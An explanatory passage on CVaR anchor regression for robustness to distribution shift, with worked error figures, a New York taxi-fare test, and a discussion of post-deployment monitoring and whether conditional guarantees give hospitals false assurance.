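CVaR anchor regression separates the two parts of each environment's error. Let μ_e be the average error in environment e, Var_e(R) the variance of the error around that average, and w_e the environment's share of the data. For a chosen share s, the method minimises

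$$\sum_e w_e\,\mathrm{Var}_e(R)\;+\;(1+\lambda)\,\max_q \sum_e q_e\,\mu_e^2,$$

where the weights q_e add up to 1 and none exceeds w_e/s. The second term is the average of μ_e² over the worst share s of the environments, multiplied by 1 + λ. Setting s = 1 gives ordinary anchor regression.

The proof changes only in the step that finds the worst shift. The set now allows any environment to become up to 1/s times as common, and the shifts are then stretched by √(1 + λ). If s is at most the smallest environment's share, the set contains every training shift even at λ = 0.

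Londschien's example has two features, each the sum of a shift, a hidden variable and noise. Y is the sum of the two hidden variables and noise. The example's equations give these errors.

| Method | Error in common environments | Error in rare environments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, λ = 9 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, s = 0.1 and λ = 0 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

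Both robust methods cover the rare shift, but the CVaR version has a lower error in both kinds of environment because it doesn't protect needlessly against large shifts in the common direction.

The CVaR model's error in the common environments is 3.45, which exceeds its limit of 3.35 even though their shifts are inside the set. This happens because the guarantee assumes average noise, and outcomes in these environments are noisier than average. Londschien accepts this deliberately, because a method that minimised the total error in the worst environments would give the most weight to noisy ones, where a different model may not help. In another of the paper's examples, that approach did worse than ordinary anchor regression.

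Londschien also tested the method on New York taxi fares. The models trained on 6 million trips from July 2019, with 261 pickup zones as environments, and the test trips came from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering s and λ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of zones while the average across zones stayed about the same. This worked for linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, although the theorem covers only linear models. But the models compared were chosen because they had similar average errors in April, which a developer wouldn't have known in July.

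### How quickly would monitoring notice?

Because a guarantee can fail in so many ways, a hospital should keep checking the model after deployment. In the example with the new device, the error is 3.08, above the guaranteed maximum of 1.80. With Gaussian errors and a 5% risk of a false alarm, a hospital needs about 40 patients' outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting the excess. If the error were only 2.00, it would need about 1,100. A hospital that follows up one patient in twenty would have used the model on about 800 patients by the time it had enough outcomes in the first case, and about 22,000 in the second.

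Priye and colleagues simulated a failure of this kind with models that sort customer requests. They turned a small share of confident, correct answers into errors and left the inputs unchanged, so data on the inputs couldn't help detect the shift. Their monitor checked the true label for 5% of the traffic. When the shift had a severity of 2.5%, the monitor detected it only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes.

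Even when the inputs do change, the cause can be unclear. Tripling the lab's noise variance raises the variance of X from 2 to 4, and so does raising the variance of access from 1 to 3. The error at weight 0.8 is 2.96 in the first case and 1.76 in the second, so the same rise in the variance of X could mean that the guarantee has failed or that it still holds.

New labels allow a developer to certify the model again, but it may then answer fewer requests. In simulations by Priye and colleagues, recalibrating after a 5% shift brought precision back to 91%, but the model then answered only about half of the requests. After a 10% shift, no run produced a certificate, and the model answered nothing, which is safe as long as people are available to take over.

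Monitoring accuracy also misses the harm in the radiotherapy example, where the squared error doesn't change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that accuracy sometimes falls when a model benefits patients, and a hospital that reacts to accuracy alone might withdraw a useful model. Hospitals should therefore monitor treatments and survival as well.

### Is a conditional guarantee false assurance?

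A limit of 1.80 looks more certain than the assumptions behind it. A buyer may remember the number and forget that it depends on a list of causes, a bound on access and an assumed straight-line relationship. The guarantee could do more harm than having none if it leads the buyer to monitor the model less carefully or use it in a place the developer never considered.

The best reply is that models without a guarantee depend on assumptions too. Oberst and colleagues note that ordinary least squares already minimises a worst-case loss over shifts whose second moment is no larger than in training. A developer who declines to choose a bound has in effect chosen λ = 0, and others can't dispute that choice as they could a stated bound.

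This reply is convincing for assumptions that people can check. A lab can run 50 samples twice on a new device and easily detect a threefold rise in noise variance from the differences between the paired readings. A survey can show whether access has moved beyond the bound. The reply is much less convincing for assumptions about the shape of an effect outside the observed range, or about how doctors will respond to predictions they haven't seen yet. A developer can state these assumptions openly, but the hospital may find out that one was wrong only from what happens to its patients.
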